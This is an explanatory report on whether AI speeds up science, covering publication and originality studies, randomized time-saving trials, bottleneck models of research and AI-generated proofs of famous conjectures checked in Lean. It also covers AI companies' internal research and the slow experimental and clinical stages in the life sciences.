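Studies of AI as a research method go back further and report even larger differences. Qianyue Hao and colleagues published the best-known study in *Nature* in January 2026. They classified more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences by whether the authors had used AI, including older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received more citations, and led research teams earlier.

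The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has written with one of the team, stresses in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* that these are associations, not effects. Scientists in large, well-funded laboratories have more data to analyse and more colleagues who can program, and would publish more than average even without AI. Prolific scientists are also more likely to use any given method at least once. If 5% of papers use AI and anyone with one such paper counts as an AI user, a scientist with two papers has a 10% chance of being counted, while a scientist with forty has an 87% chance. A threefold gap therefore does not mean that taking up AI will triple a scientist's output.

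Hao and colleagues also found that AI research covered a roughly 4.6% narrower range of topics than other research. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar concentration in most fields. AI papers on popular topics were also less connected to each other, even though many built on the same earlier work. This is also a correlation, and the availability of data may explain it.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) tested whether individual AI papers were more original by comparing 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, all published between 2004 and 2024. They also separated papers that imported an existing AI model from those that adapted a model to a problem in their own field. For example, a biologist imports a model by running standard image-recognition software on pictures of cells, and adapts one by redesigning the software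 to follow cells as they divide.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each kind of paper was than a paper without AI to reach each of three marks of originality or influence. The figures are adjusted for field, year, number of authors and similar factors.

| Outcome | Imported model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for unusual combinations of sources | 19.1 | 12.0 |
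| Introduced a phrase that later papers reused | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Top tenth for citations within three years | 7.5 | 12.0 |

Papers that import a model have their largest advantage in how unusual their mix of sources is, which is the easiest measure to score well on. As Ding, Lawson and Shapira point out, a paper that applies image recognition to cell biology has to cite both computer science and biology, so its sources look unusual whether or not it discovers anything. New phrases are better evidence of new ideas, and papers that import a model have almost no advantage on that measure. Adapting a model takes more skill and time than importing one, so the teams that do it may also be stronger in other ways.

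These results could hold even if researchers were studying a narrower range of topics. For example, a thousand laboratories could each apply the same image-recognition model to a different type of cell. Every paper would combine biology with computer science in an unusual way, but the laboratories would all be studying much the same question.

Language models may have the opposite effect on what researchers read. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv documents that people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google, before and after the change. Bing users became 26.3% more likely to open books, and also opened newer and less-cited work. This comparison does not depend on detecting AI in writing, so it avoids the main weakness of the output estimates. But it only covers what people opened, and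 they may not have used any of it in their research.

### What experiments show about time

Giving AI to researchers at random can separate its effect from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released in late 2024, seemed to be the most impressive experiment of this type until MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper reported that a large company had introduced an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials. Leading economists had praised it. Readers could not check the result because the company was unnamed and its data were private. Much of the evidence about AI inside companies has the same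 weakness.

The randomized experiments are more modest. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people could reproduce a published paper's result by running its code. Five members of the team worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with the order and the use of AI randomized. They could use a coding agent in half of the 50 sessions and only ordinary web searches in the other half.

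Sessions without the AI agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help. It was most useful for installing software and getting old code to run. Researchers rarely enjoy these tasks and learn little about the result from doing them.

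Nadgir and colleagues did not assess whether the reproduced results were correct. They estimate that a job that takes two hours by hand takes about 57 minutes with the agent, so a researcher still saves time if any further checking takes less than an hour. The study had only five participants, all of whom co-wrote it, so the result may not hold for other researchers.

A smaller trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, did measure accuracy. It had people extract data from papers on infectious diseases both with and without AI. The task took 27.5 minutes on average with AI and 34.5 minutes without, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference. Experts judged every answer correct in both cases. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research staff extracted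 information from the plans for medical trials faster and more accurately with AI than without it.

Extraction and reproduction have clear right answers, so they are easier to check than AI's reading of a literature. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), an interview study, drug researchers said AI sped up their searches but sometimes invented papers or summarised real ones wrongly. Several checked its answers against the original publications, and one stopped using it to find literature. Another said AI made writing database queries much faster, but reading the results still took most of the time.

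People can also use the time AI saves them to do more work. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and Fong (2026) gave teaching assistants AI drafts of feedback for a random selection of student work. The assistants gave feedback more often and wrote more of it, and its quality did not fall, but they spent slightly more time on feedback in total. This was a teaching task, but researchers with AI assistance might likewise run extra checks on their results rather than work less.

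*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by far the largest experiment, tested whether AI comments lead authors to revise their papers. In mid-2024, the researchers sent authors AI feedback on a random half of 31,020 preprints. Within a month, those authors had posted 4.4 revised versions per 100 papers, compared with 3.9 in the other half. The effect was clearest among authors who were early in their careers or worked outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments.

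Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the revised papers were better. The other half of the authors received no email, so a reminder of the paper, rather than the comments, might have prompted some of the revisions. Many authors probably never read the comments, so the effect on those who did would be larger than the average effect.

Later feedback tools may find more serious problems. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials in which two computer science conferences offered authors comments from a Google tool before submission. Among those who wrote theory papers, 35.4% said the tool had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The tool added work for them, which would count as a loss in a study that measured only time saved.

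## Why might faster researchers not mean faster science?

AI could help every academic finish more papers without making reliable knowledge grow any faster. A paper adds to knowledge only after someone has run the experiments, checked the results and read the paper, and those steps may stay as slow as before. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is likely to widen a gap between production and progress that existed long before language models. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

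### More papers, but not more breakthroughs

The yearly number of new papers rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Narayanan and Kapoor found no measure of progress that had risen to match. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the scientists rated older ones about as important as newer ones. About 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the share was 50%, although this may only mean that committees take longer to recognise a breakthrough.

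Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published the best-known evidence in Nature in 2023. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index, which compares how often later work cites a paper alone with how often it also cites the paper's sources. For papers, the index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers, usually from the next five years, that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. A high score suggests the paper replaced earlier work. The average score fell over the decades, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same.

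*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose papers with complete records average 0 in both 1950 and 2010, but reference lists are missing for 30% of papers from 1950 and only 5% from 2010. The average score would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 even if research had not changed.

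In one large database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up a random sample of these papers and found that 93% did have references in the original. When they removed all papers with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank but remained.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). The reply used the critics' own data and statistical model and still found a decline, about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). That paper, which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies use the same few databases, so they may share errors. Studies of wording avoid this problem,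 and they also report declines, for instance in American patents and social science papers. The average paper has therefore probably become less disruptive, but the size of the change is uncertain. If the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed the same, breakthroughs are arriving about as often as before, even though many more papers are being published.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working to improve it. Growth per researcher had fallen in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

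Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) call this a demanding measure in a draft of *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter that shares its title with the Google survey. Suppose ten researchers once raised the number of transistors on a chip from 1,000 to 2,000, and 180 researchers later raise it from one million to two million in the same time. Each researcher then achieves one eighteenth as much as before if progress is counted in doublings, but adds about 5,600 transistors instead of 100. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether people benefit from each doubling or from each extra transistor. Either way, steady percentage growth has needed more and more research effort, so AI may have to add a lot of effort just to maintain it.

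### Crowded attention

Johan Chu and James Evans suggest that the number of papers is part of the problem. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, they argue that when a field publishes many papers a year, researchers fall back on those that are already widely cited, and papers with new ideas rarely join them.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each write two papers a year and read 100. The average paper gets 50 readers, or 5% of the field. If the field grows to 10,000 researchers with the same habits, the average paper still gets 50 readers, but that is 0.5% of the field. Two colleagues are then much less likely to have read the same new paper. If AI then doubles the number of papers each person writes but not the number they read, the average paper gets 25 readers.

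The evidence for this mechanism is a correlation between field size and citation patterns. Large fields may also be mature ones, where researchers cite the same classics because they have settled the basic questions. Wu and colleagues note that the exceptions to declining disruptiveness often come from young or rapidly changing fields. AI may also change what people read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that Bing's chatbot led its users to newer and less-cited work, the opposite of what one might fear from reading Chu and Evans.

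The cause of slow progress matters for predicting AI's effect. Faster researchers should help if problems have become harder, as Bloom's results suggest, but they could make things worse if there are already too many papers to read. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems explain much, because new fields such as molecular biology keep opening up easier ones. Both causes could slow progress in the same field.

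### Errors and unexplained predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could slow progress even if overproduction is not to blame. They have collected errors in the use of machine learning from more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A common error is testing a model on data it was trained on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool. Later researchers may waste years building on such results.

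People looking for errors compiled these collections, so they do not show how common errors are in AI-based research as a whole. Simpler tools cause errors too. A 2016 study found that one in five genetics papers had errors related to Excel, which turned gene names such as Septin 2 into dates, yet few geneticists would conclude that spreadsheets have slowed their field.

A model can also predict well without explaining anything. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements accurately because they kept adding small circles to the orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will make it similarly easy to keep wrong theories. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on ten million orbits predicted new ones well without learning the law of gravity.

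### How much can one fast stage speed up the whole?

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. It also applies to a research project whose stages follow one another. If AI makes a share p of the project's time s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-month project consists of four months of reading, coding and writing and six months of experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 months, a speedup of 1.56. The speedup can never exceed 1.67, because the experiments still take six months. Making the first part a hundred times as fast instead of ten raises the speedup only to 1.66. Applying the tenfold speedup to 80% of the work instead of 40% would raise it to 3.6.

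In the March 2026 version of their chapter, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl use a model without this ceiling. They divide research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. Overall productivity is the product of the productivities of these stages:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

When a chemist looks for a molecule that binds to a protein, γ is the chance that a candidate binds, so the search takes 1/γ tests on average. If AI raises γ from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the average search takes 100 tests instead of 1,000. Productivity rises tenfold, although each test takes as long as before.

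The two formulas differ because the times of successive stages add up, while their chances of success multiply. The tenfold gain also depends on Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's assumption that a team employs only as many scientists as its tests require. A team that needs fewer tests therefore becomes smaller, and its output per scientist rises. A university laboratory with a fixed staff would gain less unless it found more questions and ideas to work on.

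Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general formula, in which a parameter θ sets how much slow tasks limit total output. When θ is −1, tasks combine as in Amdahl's law. When θ is 0, a large enough gain at one task can raise total output without limit. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where θ appears to be negative in every field and is about −1 in the median one. These estimates are only indirect evidence, because they come from differences between people on research teams, not between stages of research. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast.

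The table shows the largest possible speedup in Jones's model if AI became infinitely productive at different sets of tasks. It assumes that θ is −1 and that machines and other non-labour inputs initially account for a third of the research budget.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| All the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
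| All of those and 25% of the tasks people do | 4 |
| All of those and 90% of the tasks people do | 225 |

Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5 in the second row, because the remaining tasks take two thirds of the time. Jones gets 2.25 because researchers also spend the money they save on the remaining tasks, which makes those tasks 1.5 times as fast. By the same reasoning, the ceiling of 1.67 in the ten-month project would rise to 2.78 if the experiments took 60% of the budget and more money could speed them up. Extra money can speed up experiments held back by a lack of laboratory equipment, but not those that have to wait for mice to age.

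Amdahl's law fits most current uses of language models better, because reading, coding and writing with AI mainly save time. The multiplying model fits tools that help researchers choose better experiments. A project can benefit in both ways. If AI speeds up the ten-month project by a factor of 1.56 and also doubles its chance of success, the researcher makes about 3.1 times as many discoveries per year.

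When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted *Could AI slow science?*, a reader objected that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it criticises are talking about very different future systems. Jones's figures also support this objection, since the model allows a tenfold speedup once AI does about half of the research tasks people do now, provided it does them extremely well. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against expecting a tenfold speedup from writing and coding assistants, but a much weaker one against expecting it from systems that could also run experiments.

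### More work for referees and funders

If academics write 40% more papers, they also have more papers to referee. An author who writes two papers a year, each needing three reports, should review six papers a year in return. With 40% more papers, that rises to more than eight. The true number is higher because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, where it is reviewed again.

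Journals are already reporting more submissions, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). Editors can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of careful research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl repeat the Kusumegi team's concern that editors will rely on authors' reputations and universities instead. That would hurt the researchers who gain most from AI's help with English, because many of them work at less famous institutions.

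In *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two American senators who want to accelerate science, Kapoor and Narayanan report that submissions to AI conferences have risen tenfold since 2015. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT and reflects the growth of the field itself, so language models did not start the problem.

Some institutions have responded by limiting submissions. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, capped applications at six per lead researcher per year after one person had submitted more than forty in a single round. That October, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. These rules reduce the number of documents to assess but do not help anyone decide which are good. The arXiv rule also moves some of that work to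 journals and conferences.

Universities have a similar problem in hiring and promotion. According to The Point's *ai scientists are changing research institutions*, nobody has worked out how to adjust for output inflated by AI. A committee that still counts papers will favour candidates who use AI to write more of them, whether or not their research is better.

### "Do more, less well"

Researchers may also put less work into each paper, as the model by Duede and colleagues predicts. In the model, scientists stop improving a paper once their time is better spent on another. It assumes that AI makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing, so any harm it predicts comes from incentives alone. Nature's *Scientists using LLMs will ‘do more, less well’, modelling study predicts* (2026) brought the model to wider attention on 31 July.

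In the model, a scientist first spends a fixed time finding out how valuable a project is, then drops it or develops it. Developing it involves some required work, such as making figures and formatting references. After that, the scientist can keep improving the paper, for example with further experiments, but each extra week adds less than the one before. The effect of AI depends on which of these steps it speeds up.

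| Work that AI speeds up | Share of projects published | Completeness of each paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a project is promising | Falls | Falls |
| Required work before publication | Rises | Falls |
| Optional improvements | May rise or fall | Rises |

A simplified example in which all projects are equally valuable shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a paper takes six months to become publishable, and each month of improvements after that adds 63% of the value still missing. The scientist does best to spend 2.2 months improving it, which brings it to 89% of its possible value. If AI cuts the six months to three, the scientist does best to stop improving the paper after 1.7 months, at 83% of its possible value. The scientist then finishes 73% more papers, each about 7% less valuable. If AI instead doubles the speed of the improvements, the scientist does best to bring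 each paper to 94% of its possible value.

Even in the case where each paper becomes less complete, the scientist produces 60% more value per month, so the model does not predict slower science. But it leaves out effects that could reduce the total. Referees and readers have 73% more papers to handle, and the 7% missing from a paper might be the check that would have revealed a mistake. Duede and colleagues also hold institutions' rules fixed, which they consider reasonable only in the short run. Nobody has yet tested whether researchers are behaving as the model predicts.

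The result suggests that AI developers could improve papers more by speeding up robustness checks and follow-up analyses than by speeding up formatting and drafting. Coding agents can already help with such checks, so they may affect paper quality differently than earlier writing assistants did.

### Can AI check research as well as produce it?

AI can also reduce the burden on evaluators. If submissions rise by half and AI cuts the time per review by a third, referees spend the same total time reviewing. Many referees already use AI, but the time saved helps science only if their reviews remain useful. Language models tend to rate nearly every idea fairly well, whereas experts rate weak ones harshly, so a model may be better at finding specific mistakes than at deciding what to reject.

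The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError both use AI to look for errors in published papers. Suppose such a tool checks 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain a serious error. If it finds 80 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers, it produces 125 warnings, 80 of them correct. A person then has to examine 125 papers instead of 1,000, which could make possible checks that no journal can afford today. But if the journal published the warnings without examining them, it would falsely accuse 45 authors. The tool would also miss 20 serious errors.

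AI is also making it easier to repeat other people's work, as Nadgir and colleagues showed, and to find gaps in papers before submission, as in the two conference trials of Google's tool. In mathematics, software can already check formal proofs, but people still have to confirm that a proof establishes the intended statement and judge whether the result matters.

Tools for checking published research will have a limited effect while researchers get little credit for checking. Unshared code and data are another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of about 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data or code, and 93% did not. An agent that could rerun any analysis in an hour would be of little use for those papers. Journals could solve this by changing their rules to require the files before publication.

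Narayanan and Kapoor want funders to pay for replication, error detection and research on questions that current AI cannot help with, instead of encouraging faster adoption. They also suggest that promotion committees count only work that is hard to automate, such as new theories. They admit that researchers would soon learn to game any new measure, and that real progress often becomes clear only after a hiring decision is due. Still, they see a reason for hope, because if papers become easy enough to produce, counting them may become so obviously useless that universities have to stop.

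There is much more evidence that reviewers use AI than that institutions have changed how they reward researchers. Reviewers can start using a chatbot on their own, even against a journal's rules, but a single university cannot easily stop counting papers while its graduates compete for jobs at universities that still count them. The submission limits at arXiv and the National Institutes of Health show that institutions can act within a few years once the volume becomes unmanageable, but so far they have not changed what earns researchers a job.

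## Which academic fields are likely to gain first?

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are already gaining, because they meet four conditions that help AI speed up research. Computers can easily check many of their results, almost all of the work is digital, little of it is delayed by experiments or human subjects, and a new theorem can be useful before any university reorganises. AI companies' research on AI nearly meets all four conditions. The life sciences, social sciences and humanities each fail to meet at least one, though some kinds of work within them could gain almost as soon.

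### Proofs that a computer can check

A model can produce wrong answers as fast as right ones, so a field's gain depends on how much work it takes to tell them apart. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a program to check. Until recently few of them did, because writing formal proofs was extremely tedious, as Cook (2026) explains in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Computer scientists had formalised even fewer of their theorems than mathematicians had. Lance Fortnow suggested on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that formal proofs in his field are probably many times as long as the human versions.

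AI models now write the formal proofs too. In September 2026 OpenAI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and published a Lean proof alongside the ordinary one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Later that month, on 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they put the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced this proof and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long some hard problems must take to solve.

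On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Three days later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, again with Lean versions. This result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities calculated from a table of numbers. A computer can calculate the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, but the number needed for the permanent grows far faster as the table gets larger.

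Experts had not expected such quick progress. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading advocate of Lean, thought AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. A month before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

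Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of code, yet volunteers needed only a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
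3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed that the proof is valid.

Only the first check required knowledge of number theory, and experts had done it in advance. Reading the proof would take far longer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. A referee who read 20 pages every working day would need about 13 years.

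Alpöge's announcement also led another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, to release his draft proof of the hypothesis early. He had worked on it for almost 12 years and written its 940 pages himself. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. AI can therefore also help check papers written by people, but someone who understands the argument still has to decide whether each reported problem is real.

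### How many mathematicians use AI, and who has access?

AI has spread quickly among mathematicians. The evidence for this comes from preprints, since one company employee with an unreleased model could prove a famous theorem without any wider adoption. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined all 152 preprints posted in two areas of mathematics between 14 and 18 September 2026. Of these, 53 (34.9%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it only for such things as language and figures, six reported no use, and 85 had no statement. The true share that used AI for mathematics was therefore between 35% and 91%, depending on how many of the 85 preprints without a statement did so.

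Epoch AI's *AI in math* covers mathematics preprints more widely. The share that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If the share acknowledging AI use followed a logistic curve to 100%, it would go from 10% to 90% in eight or nine months. No technology described so far has spread that fast among its users. But acknowledgements can also rise because more of the authors who use AI disclose it. Springer, for example, told the editors of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year.

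Most mathematicians do not have access to the AI systems used for the best-known proofs. In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) notes that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by a group of mathematicians, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

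Even released models can be expensive for a student. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities, according to DeepTech. About 17% paid $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, for the top version of ChatGPT. More than half of those who used AI for research said they did not like using it. Many paid because they feared falling behind others in publishing.

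Free access to ChatGPT is growing. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications to its July pilot, covering up to 65,000 researchers, for a first group of only 10,000. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants. Each gives one researcher and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than the one some of the students were buying.

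### A correct proof that nobody understands

Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026). Many mathematicians consider this lack of understanding a serious loss. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no person understood the proof or could take responsibility for it. The association also argued that AI companies value technical validity above understanding and hold too much power over research. It doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the statement appeared before the Lean community had finished its checks.

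De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so Alpöge's code does not count as one. But whether the hypothesis is true does not depend on their definition. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume it, such as Lowell Schoenfeld's 1976 limit on the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes. They can now drop that assumption without understanding Alpöge's code. So mathematics has gained reliable knowledge as well as more output.

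Even a field that gains early may still be missing much of the value. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that AI has affected mathematics more than any other science, but that proving theorems is not the field's main purpose. It gives the example of Niels Abel, who proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Évariste Galois explained which equations such formulas can solve, and his ideas changed the whole of algebra.

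*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises how Tao divides mathematical work into stages. AI is already strong at generating proofs and is quickly getting better at checking them. People still have to explain the results, publish them and work out the best version for later generations. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for this "proof digestion", which would require journals and hiring committees to change what they reward.

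Researchers are slow to understand a proof when nobody has written it for a reader. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes finding the main idea of an OpenAI paper in his own area deep inside the text, introduced as if it were obvious. The Lean version did not help him understand it. Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof.

AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how companies should release such results. It recommends that companies credit earlier work, rewrite proofs in the normal style, and fund the work of understanding them without directing that work. It also recommends that companies report how many similar problems their models failed to solve. That number matters for measuring progress, because 377 successes could come from 400 attempts or 40,000.

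Some companies have started to respond. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepted responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments AI had generated. By late October the company was calling its new manuscripts "raw research data" and had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Other institutions are still deciding how to respond. According to Forshaw, the Clay Mathematics Institute does not yet know whether to pay its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

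The people who would digest new proofs may also leave mathematics. In the survey that MIT students conducted before the Riemann proof, nearly 70% of respondents said they had become less willing to stay in mathematical research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. The questionnaire spread informally, so worried students were probably more likely to answer. Still, if even some of them leave, mathematics could have fewer people to explain a growing number of proofs.

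### What AI companies can change at once

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models rated the work, so the exact share is doubtful. But only a large change in their bias over those six months could explain the whole increase.

Research has sped up less than this share might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the bottleneck formula would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. METR estimated in October that AI had made progress at least 1.5 times as fast, which implies that AI was also helping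 with the work people led.

Claude has also improved at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test based on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Many research decisions are about what to do next, although choosing the next experiment is easier than deciding which question is worth a year's work.

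A company can reorganise faster than a university because one management controls most of what has to change. The company owns the code, the data and the computers. It can give every researcher its best models, including unreleased ones, and move staff from writing code to reviewing it. It can also see whether a new training method works from the next model's test results, without waiting for a journal to accept a paper.

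A professor who wanted to do the same would need decisions from several bodies she does not control. Her grant may pay for two assistants but not allow her to spend that money on computing instead. An ethics board has to approve any transfer of confidential data, and her university's promotion committee may still judge her by how many papers she publishes. She also has to train doctoral students, whereas a company can hire people who are already trained.

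Control over how work is organised is only part of the explanation. Drug companies are as free to reorganise as software companies, but they still have to wait for patients in clinical trials. AI companies also benefit from running experiments on their own computers. Faster research inside a company adds little to public knowledge if the company keeps its methods secret.

### Life sciences: fast searches and slow tests

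Biologists who work with existing data can gain almost as quickly as mathematicians, until they need to run an experiment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes an analysis of data from millions of mouse brain cells. Thousands of AI agents took 32 minutes to connect the effects of disrupted genes with earlier publications and suggest possible mechanisms. Scientists then had to test those suggestions in the laboratory.

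AlphaFold shows that AI can make experiments more productive. Google DeepMind could train it to predict protein structures because biologists had spent decades measuring structures and adding them to a public database. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This is plausible because a predicted structure can help a scientist interpret unclear measurements. But laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may have been growing anyway, and more structures do not necessarily mean more treatments.

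Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a general-purpose language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold.

AI can search for new enzymes quickly, but finding out what they do requires laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system similar to CRISPR. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did. To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes and observe what they do in living cells or test tubes.

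The announcement also led to a dispute over who had found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result essentially matched unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of copying it deliberately, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Whoever is right, such disputes could make scientists less willing to give unpublished data to a model whose maker also does research.

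Medicines take longest. On 9 September 2026 the company Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 trials are usually the last and largest before a company asks regulators for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AI may help find suitable patients or analyse the results, but patients have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it slows the disease. If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test, halving the design time cuts the total only from twelve to ten years.

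### Social sciences and humanities

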